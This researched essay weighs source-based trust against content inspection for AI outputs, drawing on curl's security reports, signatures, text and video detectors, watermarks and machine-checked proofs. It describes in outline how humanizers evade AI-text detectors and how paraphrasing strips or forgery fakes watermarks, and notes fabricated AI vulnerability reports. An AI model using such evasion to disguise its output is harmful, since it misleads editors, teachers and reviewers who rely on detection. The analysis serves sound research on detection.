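# Should trust in AI outputs rest on who produced them or on checking the content?

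## The question and the argument for trusting sources

Source-based trust means accepting an output, such as a text, an image or a piece of code, because of who issued it and how that issuer has behaved before. Content inspection means judging an output by examining it. Most people use both. A newspaper reader believes a war report because they trust the paper, and a shopkeeper checks a banknote by holding it up to the light. Generative AI can now produce an essay, a photograph or a software patch in seconds, while examining it properly may still take a person hours. Some platform executives, researchers and programmers have concluded that people should put less effort into examining outputs and more into establishing who issued them.

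### One project's security reports

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Strangers regularly write to its maintainers to say that they have found a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has documented what happened when those strangers began to use AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, took one machine-written report apart. It named a faulty function, reproduced a debugger session and listed the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash. The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the session and the register values were inventions.

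A maintainer who opens such a report can look at the sender's account name, the prose style, and the claim itself. Anyone can create an account, and the style may suggest that a machine wrote the report. Only testing the claim shows whether the flaw is real. The maintainer can search the code for the function and try to trigger the crash. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days.

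The project tried simpler filters first. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because it received too many worthless reports.

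The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent and were typically accurate, and that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring. The maintainers could therefore no longer judge a report's worth by whether AI had helped to write it. curl may be lucky. A Linux Foundation survey, which Zorz covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), found that low-quality AI material affects large projects most, and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

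Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a scanning service for important open-source projects. The curl project signed up, and in November 2026 the first email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for minor vulnerabilities, which partly explains why so few counted. Since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real problem, knowing that they came from Anthropic gave the maintainers some reason to take them seriously, but they still had to check the content to find out which five were vulnerabilities and which patch was dangerous.

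### Authentication, reputation and inspection

Discussions of trust in AI outputs often conflate three questions that the curl maintainers had to answer separately. Authentication establishes whether a report carrying Anthropic's name came from Anthropic. Reputation, a shared record of past conduct attached to an identity, helps show whether Anthropic's earlier reports were any good. Content inspection evaluates the report itself.

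Inspecting content can mean checking whether a machine or a person made it (origin detection) or checking whether it is true, works or is safe, whoever made it (correctness checking). At curl, origin detection became pointless once all reporters used AI. Correctness checking became easier in one respect, because AI-assisted reports now often include a good reproducer, a small test that triggers the flaw on demand.

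The word "provenance" is especially confusing here because different groups use it for different things, and two people who call for it can want quite different systems. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, it means any verifiable sign that a human or an AI wrote a text, which is what origin detection aims to find. *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, uses it for the sources that an AI system draws on in its answer. A reader who has those sources can check the claim, so this kind of provenance helps with correctness checking. In the debate about signed photographs and videos, it usually means the record of who made a file and what has happened to it since.

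### How a digital signature works

Online authentication relies largely on public-key cryptography. Suppose a researcher called Mira wants the curl team to know that a report comes from her. Her software generates a secret key, which stays on her computer, and a linked public key, which she posts on her website. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key might be the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key the number 7.

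To sign the report, the software condenses it to a single number, called a hash. Say the hash is 2. The software raises 2 to the power of the secret key, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. That 29 is Mira's digital signature, and she sends it with the report. The curl team's software raises 29 to the power of 3, divides the result (24,389) by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. It also computes the hash of the report it received. If that hash is also 2, the signature is valid. If somebody altered the report on the way and its hash became 5, the two numbers would not match.

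A forger who knows only 33 and 3 has to work out the secret key, 7. That is easy here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and the key can be calculated from those factors. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, chosen so that nobody can factor them in practice.

A valid signature shows that someone who held the secret key signed exactly this report, but that person may not have been Mira, since an impostor could put up a website in her name and post his own key. The usual remedy is a certificate, which is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party, signed by a third party whose public key the recipient already has. On the web, these third parties are certificate authorities, organisations whose signatures browsers accept, usually through a chain of several certificates. The recipient's trust in Mira's key is then only as good as the care the certificate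 authority took before signing.

Even a perfect certificate settles authentication alone. Mira may have asked a chatbot to write the report, and she may be wrong.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on sources has a definite structure, although its supporters seldom write it out in full:

1. Content inspection no longer separates good outputs from bad ones.
2. Recipients can verify the identity of the issuer.
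3. The identity they verify is that of whatever determines the output's quality.
4. A reputation attached to that identity predicts how the issuer will behave, and the prospect of losing it disciplines the issuer.

Therefore trust should rest on the source.

The argument needs all four premises. Without the first, there is no reason to give up checking the content. Without the second, impostors can pass as a trusted source. The third is the easiest to overlook. A signature might identify the company that operates an AI agent, while the quality of the agent's work depends on a model that the company replaced last week. The company's old record is then a poor guide. Without the fourth, a recipient learns only the source's name.

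The first premise is also ambiguous, because it could be about detecting an output's origin or checking whether the output is correct. The usual evidence for it concerns origin detection. Detectors make errors, and anyone training an image generator can train it against a published detector until the output passes. A short, plain sentence may carry no trace of its origin. But this evidence doesn't show that correctness checking fails. A maintainer who runs a reproducer and watches the program crash knows the bug is real, even if no one can tell who wrote the report. The argument works only if correctness checking also fails, or at least takes more effort than recipients can give. At curl it has not failed, though it now takes a lot of effort.

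The argument can support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that identity replaces inspection, so once the source is established, nobody needs to examine the content. This requires all four premises to hold nearly without exception. The weak conclusion is that identity supplements inspection, for instance by helping a maintainer decide which reports to read first or how closely to check them. This requires only that the issuer's identity carry some information that inspection has not already supplied.

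### Who holds which version

The best-known statement of the strong version comes from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in a memo of 31 December 2025 reprinted in Malik (2026). Mosseri expects AI to be able to imitate any style soon, including the blurry, unpolished look that people now take as a sign of honesty. He writes that attention must then shift to "who says something instead of what is being said". He predicts that platforms will get worse at spotting AI content as AI improves, and that marking real media will be more practical than marking fakes, with camera makers signing images when they are taken. Mosseri also promises to keep labelling AI content, so his plans are less extreme than the quoted line suggests. Malik, a technology writer, reads the memo as a bid for control that would let Instagram decide what counts as real.

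Mosseri's remark about cameras belongs to a wider argument that people should treat pictures as unproven until there is evidence that they are real, just as readers ask who wrote a sentence before believing it. On this view, engineers should work on proving what is real instead of detecting what is fake. Supporters mostly concede that a determined forger could still cheat, but they argue that making cheating difficult is enough. However, cheating is easy if the camera has only an ordinary image sensor. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that displays a generated picture, and the camera will put a valid signature on a photograph of a fake. The camera's identity is then genuine, but the third premise is false because the screen determined what the picture shows.

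*The Verification Crisis* (2026), a paper based on a survey of experts, makes a similar proposal for disinformation. It recommends a pivot from "Determining Truth", which it considers computationally intractable, to "Verifying Provenance". The experts did not want AI to decide what is true and preferred tools that show where an item came from and whether a human made it. Checking whether a human made an item is origin detection, so the proposal still relies on inspection more than its wording suggests.

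The blog essay *Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead* argues for source-based trust. It compares compulsory labels for AI content to a law requiring all counterfeit money to have the word "fake" printed on it, which only honest users would obey. Signatures instead mark what is genuine, like a seal on real banknotes. A video signed by *The Economist* deserves more trust than one from a stranger who has been online for twelve days, and when a friend phones to ask for money, it matters whether the caller is the friend, not whether the voice sounds synthetic. The essay does not demand real names, since a pseudonym with a long record can earn credibility, so trust rests on reputation rather than legal identity. It calls knowing the source a large part of the answer, without claiming it is all of it.

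Some open-source projects have gone further in practice. Vouch is a tool that lets a project restrict contributions to people for whom a trusted member has vouched. *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*, a Plone community post, quotes the tool's reasoning that the effort of preparing a contribution used to keep out people who did not understand the code, and that AI has removed that effort. This applies the strong version to outsiders, since a project can reject their work without reading it. But it is only a rule for refusing work, and the project can still read what its members submit.

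*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the fullest academic treatment, supports the weak version. It concerns AI systems that pursue and spread knowledge with little human supervision. Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start from an old point in the theory of knowledge, that no one can master every subject and so everyone depends on the testimony of others. If people are to depend on the testimony of AI agents too, they need grounds for believing it. Marchal and colleagues want to move from tools that detect AI content to an infrastructure that can verify who created something, why, and on whose authority. They give a good reason: AI origin is a poor guide to trustworthiness, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context and a harmless edit can involve AI. But they also require that an agent demonstrate competence,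 behave honestly and lay out its claims so that others can prove them wrong, which presupposes that somebody inspects the content. They also worry that identity records could be used for surveillance.

Other institutions take a similar position. In a report connected with the research project vera.ai, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) argues that detection and the authentication of trusted sources should work together, and that detection is especially useful when no provenance data exist. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) notes that signed provenance can raise confidence in the items that have it but provides no information about the many that lack it. That suggests using signed provenance first for election information, official announcements and court evidence, where a forgery would do the most harm.

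### Provenance and truth

Critics of the strong version object that a verified origin is no evidence of truth. The objection has unusual weight because the builders of provenance systems also make it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". They write for Microsoft, which co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the main standards group for signed media. C2PA (2025) likewise explains that its content credentials, the signed records that travel with a file, show whether provenance information is well-formed and untampered, not whether it is true.

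Journalists face the same gap. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), distinguishes authentication, which concerns where an item came from, from verification, which concerns whether it shows what it is said to show. A photograph may have accurate time and location data and still not support its caption. CITP concludes that both need scrutiny and that neither can substitute for the other.

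The objection works against anyone who infers the conclusion directly from the second premise. It is less effective against the full argument, which doesn't assume that a signature makes a statement true. Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on how far the consumer trusts the signer, and a defender of source-based trust can accept this. The argument then depends on the third and fourth premises, that the signer is the party that determines quality and that its record is informative.

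That record is also what an attacker would most want to fake. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, discusses a *Washington Post* investigation of an obscure one-person website that had become a key source for chatbots answering questions about the American midterm elections. The site's owner meant no harm, but the chatbots repeated some of its errors. Chua concludes that propagandists once had to produce a falsehood and then find a trustworthy-looking channel to carry it, but now they may only need to get an AI system to treat them as a good source. The website became a key source because its pages happened to suit the way language models take in text, which is not evidence of a reliable record.

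## How well inspection detects AI-made content

AI detectors, which people usually cite when they argue that inspection has failed, have a mixed record. As of 2026, the best text detectors almost never flag human writing as AI-made, and they catch nearly everything a chatbot writes in response to a simple request. They miss far more when someone has disguised the text. Many published video detectors do little better than guessing on clips from the newest generators.

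### How text detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Some detectors run a finished text through a language model, measure how probable each word was given the words before it, and combine these probabilities into a number called perplexity. If the words of a four-word sentence had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Predicting each word was then about as hard, on average, as guessing among three equally likely options. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly pick likely words. Human writing contains more unlikely words, and they are spread less evenly. Detector makers call this unevenness burstiness. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses both measures.

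Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, are trained classifiers. Their developers collect large numbers of human and AI texts and train a neural network to tell them apart, without specifying which features it should use. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the network mistakes for AI and train it further on those.

Both kinds of detector give each text a score and count it as AI-made if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags) but raises the false negative rate (the share of AI texts that it misses). To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

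### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can exceed a maximum AUROC, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference between how often any one property occurs in human writing and how often it occurs in machine writing.

Suppose every text is plain, mixed or ornate. People write these kinds 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the shares of human and machine texts that have the same property. Here it is 0.3, because 50% of the machine texts are ornate and 20% of the human ones are. It would be 0 if people and the model wrote each kind equally often, and 1 if they never wrote the same kind.

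Being flagged by a detector is itself a property of a text. The share of AI texts that a detector catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts that it wrongly flags by at most the TV. In the example, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of AI texts. Adding up this limit over all possible false positive rates gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.3, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. The best possible detector in this example, which ranks ornate texts as most likely to be AI-made and plain ones as least likely, reaches 0.695.

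The theorem does not determine how large the TV is for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved, and they found that it fell from the smallest to the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They could estimate it only crudely, by sorting the model's vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of those groups.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can look at more text. With two independent texts from the same writer, the TV in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.39, and with more texts it approaches 1. As long as human and machine writing differ at all, enough text will reveal the difference. This helps a teacher with a term's worth of essays from one student more than it helps an editor with a single letter from a stranger.

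### Tests on undisguised text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. On medium and long passages, Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9979, even on short reviews. The open-source detector was often no better than chance, so detectors vary too much to be judged as a group.

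An AUROC of 0.9979 is possible only if the TV is at least 0.93, because the ceiling equals 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Models have improved greatly since GPT-2, yet their default prose is still easy to tell from human writing, which is consistent with the theorem. Companies train chatbots to give useful answers, and that doesn't require their prose to match what people write.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test with the detector versions available in June 2026. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading models then wrote one set of passages from a short, plain prompt and another imitating a particular author's style.

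| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific style imitations missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

A detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of around 0.6%, or 60 wrongly flagged texts in every 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be about 5% (0.994^495). The uncertainty is somewhat larger because each author supplied five passages, which are not fully independent. Pangram reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from its own audits. Confirming that figure with the same confidence would take around 30,000 human-written passages with no errors.

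Detectors can wrongly flag more human writing when the text is short. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the thresholds of nine openly available detectors so that each flagged about 1% of human documents. When they cut the documents to 50 words, one detector flagged 61% of the human ones. Others stayed steady, so anyone screening chat messages or short exam answers needs to know how their detector performs at that length.

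### Imitation, rewriting and humanizers

The lower half of the table covers text written when a user asked the model for a style other than its default. The three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations. They missed about a quarter or more of the scientific ones, but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's misses from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

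Detectors have more trouble with human text that a model has rewritten. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and compared such rewrites with text that a model had written from scratch. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two best detectors caught 91% and 94% of the text written from scratch, but only 31% and 15% of the rewritten human text. When a model rewrote its own output, they still caught 78% and 83%. The detectors were openly available and the models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial products.

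It is debatable whether the missed human texts count as errors. If a person worked out the argument and a model polished the sentences, the wording is AI-made but the ideas are human. Perrone and Romano treat an unflagged text of this kind as a miss. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, worry instead that such texts will be flagged. They had a model improve the prose of published abstracts, a use that many universities allow. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, so a student who follows the rules could still be accused.

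Karr and colleagues also ran the original abstracts through the detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of those from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. The newer flags may not be false positives, since the researchers may have used AI to write these abstracts. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and scores were higher for texts with many long, academic words. Vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, and the detectors flagged none of their abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

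Detection did worst in the study against humanizers, commercial tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. After one humanizer processed the AI rewrites, Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still worked well against a different humanizer, but warned that their results would not last. A detector's score is good evidence only against tools its developers have already seen.

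Humanizers, the tools used to disguise AI-written text, can also change its details. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that were not anyone's actual words, but even for numbers and names alone, 10 of the 11 tools altered something in at least a fifth of the documents. Checking the facts might therefore catch a text that a detector has missed.

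### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. For 2026, its chairs required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. They then ran the submissions through Pangram, a detector that splits each paper into passages of a few hundred words and reports the percentage it classifies as AI text. According to NeurIPS (2026), 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%.

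The chairs were surprised and looked for mistakes. They tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference with a similar style, which predated ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. They also had a model edit or rewrite passages from ten of those papers. Pangram passed the permitted kinds of editing and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. The chairs then repeated the screening with stretches of about 100 words, which misses more AI text but is less likely to flag a long passage because of a few sentences.

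The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule. Widespread detector error can't explain these numbers. At the false positive rate of under 0.1% that they cite, 969 human-written papers would produce about one false flag, and even at 0.6% there would be about six.

The detector's score alone decided only 77 of the 178 rejections. The chairs rejected another 79 submissions on a somewhat lower score because of what they knew about the authors, such as several solo papers or another rejected submission. In the remaining 22 cases, the detector had flagged at least half of the paper and the author had denied using AI or left the question blank. For the 123 doubtful submissions, authors had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using any AI on the text. The chairs expect such records to become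 normal. They inspected the content first, and when that left them unsure, they considered who had written the paper and how.

One rejected researcher objected that nobody had calibrated the detector for this use. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, this researcher ran papers by the track's chairs through Pangram and got scores between 24% and 69%, but conceded that such scores don't prove AI authorship. All the scores were below 80%, the threshold at which a score alone triggered a demand for evidence, but a paper scoring 69% could still have been rejected if its author had declared no AI use.

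Another objection applies even if every flag is correct. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argues that reviewers mostly care who had the ideas, while a detector can only show who wrote the words. Suppose 100 authors each submit a paper: 40 think and write for themselves, 40 let AI do both, and 20 have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A perfect detector flags 60 papers, including the 40 that reviewers want to keep out. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting a poor one through, automatic rejection does as much harm as good when two-thirds of the flagged papers are poor, as they are here. With 25 authors in the last group instead of 20, the share drops to 62% and automatic rejection does more harm than good.

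Jessica made up these proportions, and she thinks that for now the large number of questionable papers is a bigger problem than the loss of a few good ones. The chairs also say that a reviewer can't tell from the text whether an author checked what the AI wrote, so the author should have to show that they did. That is a reasonable rule for a conference that announced it in advance, but it uses origin as a stand-in for quality, which the chairs did not measure.

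### Video

Detection works less well on video. For *DF26*, published in September 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of a person speaking in public and generated 2,420 imitations with seven recent video models. All the clips were silent and five seconds long. Nine published detectors, trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70, where 0.50 is chance. One that had scored 0.94 on a previous benchmark dropped to 0.50. Volunteers recognised 76% of the real clips but only 53% of the fakes.

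The earlier Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower than on academic tests. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason the academic results had looked so encouraging. They added a very simple classifier to a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to detect fakes, and it scored within about 0.01 of the best specialised detector on a large benchmark. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of a detector's forensic skill.

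Outdated training data explain part of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single newer generator, its AUROC rose to 0.93 or more on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at 0.70 on the fourth. Training on a different generator improved overall performance very little. Detectors can also pick up traces that people can't. Volunteers identified only a quarter of the fakes from one generator, and they mistook real clips for fakes at about the same rate, while the best detector reached 0.84 on the same material.

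Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a commercial detector that its makers constantly retrain on new fakes. Its AUROC on video from unfamiliar generators rose from 0.86 to 0.94 over successive versions. Miyachi and Uys work for the company that sells it, but they also report an unfavorable result. The detector caught only 24% of the fakes in the social media videos from 2024 at a false positive rate of 1%. A platform that screens millions of mostly genuine videos could not tolerate a much higher false positive rate, so it would miss most fakes of this kind.

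### Watermarks

Besides the accidental traces that detectors search for, a model's developer can add one on purpose, called a watermark. In a popular scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues tested, the software uses each word to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and the model prefers green words when choosing the next one. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone who knows the rule can repeat the splits and count the green words. If the lists are equally long, about 100 of every 200 words in ordinary writing will be green, and a 200-word text with 150 green words almost certainly carries the watermark. The test needs a reasonable amount of text, because an ordinary 20-word passage will reach the same proportion, 15 or more green words, by chance about 2% of the time.

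Watermarking combines the two approaches, because inspecting the text for a mark identifies its source, such as a particular company's model. The mark is in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting, unlike signed file metadata, which a screenshot removes. Watermarking also avoids the limit on how well detection can work, because it deliberately makes machine text different from human text.

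Watermarking works only for companies that take part, and people can remove or forge watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an outsider could learn a model's pattern and write text that the detector attributes to the model. A digital signature is much harder to fake and covers the exact text, whereas a watermark shows only that some of the text probably passed through a certain model.

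Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Those who deploy such systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

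The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes a voluntary code from June 2026 that explains how companies can comply. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code generally calls for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is enough. The law firm PLMJ adds that the code counts watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists. According to the European Commission's summary, the duty to disclose AI text on public matters doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control, so a responsible editor can replace a label about origin.

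Anthropic has signed the code and now watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the watermark's limits. A mark indicates only that Claude may have processed a text, which includes proofreading or translating an essay that a person wrote. The absence of a mark doesn't prove that a text was written without AI, because the passage may be too short, someone may have edited it heavily, or it may come from a model without marking. For now, ordinary readers cannot check for the text watermark; only selected groups can, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some business customers.

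### What survives of the first premise

Inspection is unreliable at identifying AI-written text only when someone has disguised the text or the detector is older than the generator. If a good detector flags a passage of a few hundred words, that is strong evidence that AI contributed to the wording. A clean result is weak evidence that a person wrote the passage, because a determined cheat can get one by using a humanizer. Detectors therefore work best against careless or hurried people, who seem to have been numerous at NeurIPS, and worst against the propagandists and fraudsters who worry people most.

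The other reading of the premise, that people can no longer check whether an output is correct, needs separate evidence.

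## Checking whether an output is correct

How well people can check whether an output is correct depends on the kind of output. A computer can now verify a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, and it makes no difference who wrote it. Research proposals are much harder to check. Even experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better, and AI models are worse at judging them than experts are.

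### Before use, after use or never

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A shopper can try on a dress in the shop but has to open a can of tuna to find out how it tastes. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which the buyer can't judge even afterwards. One of their examples is appendix removal. The surgeon who recommended the operation gets paid whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and the patient feels the same afterwards in both cases.

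A machine-checked proof is a search good, because the recipient can run the checker before relying on the theorem. A code patch is partly a search good and partly an experience good, because a maintainer can test it before installing it, but some faults appear only in use. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice doesn't crash, so the owner discovers the bug only when the accounts don't add up, or never discovers it.

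A medical answer is usually a credence good for the patient, who can't easily judge its quality even after acting on it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore throat that they don't need antibiotics, and they recover within a week. Most sore throats clear up anyway, so the recovery is poor evidence that the answer was right. A doctor with a throat swab could have judged the answer much better. Research proposals are hard even for specialists to judge, because projects may take years, good ideas can fail through bad luck, and nobody sees what rejected proposals would have produced.

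The same output can therefore be a credence good for one person and a search good for another, and new tools can move it from one class to the other. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, so everyone else had to trust the few specialists who could check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line version that a computer can check.

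### Why a proof checker can ignore the author

Claude wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core is a fairly small program called the kernel, which contains a few axioms and rules of inference. Suppose a proof has established that 6 is even and that the square of any even number is even. If the next line is "the square of 6 is even", the kernel accepts it because one of its rules permits that step. It would reject "the square of 6 is odd", and the proof would fail. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or a language model, so a digital signature on the file would not make the proof any more valid.

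Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model must try again. Only the checker has to be right, and it is small enough for people to examine closely, though it can still contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a bug in Lean's kernel of the kind that can let a false proof through.

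Running several independent checkers reduces that risk. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted it, but nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was nonetheless more confident in this proof than in any other he had come across.

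### Whether the theorem is the right one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they think it means. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A programmer might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this formal version is false.

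That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the programmer had accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, and the checker would accept a very short proof of it.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, announced in October 2026, had a milder version of this problem. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed it. In their statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem it proves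 is the one OpenAI announced.

The committee compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It found that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. It then devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers don't test for. The committee withheld the proof materials while it reviewed them, so outsiders had to rely on its word. On 25 November, after some controversy, it released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed.

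Sometimes the formal theorem is clearly different from the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, by Xena's count. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

There is more reason to trust the Riemann proof, because mathematicians had reviewed Lean's definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed. However, the company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds, since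 a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, argues that checking definitions takes so much expert time that mathematicians are tempted to skip it and build on statements that nobody has reviewed. Even when experts do review the definitions, everyone else has to trust their judgement. But readers only need that trust for a few thousand lines of definitions, and they don't have to trust whoever wrote the millions of lines of proof.

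### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests cover only the inputs they try, while Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

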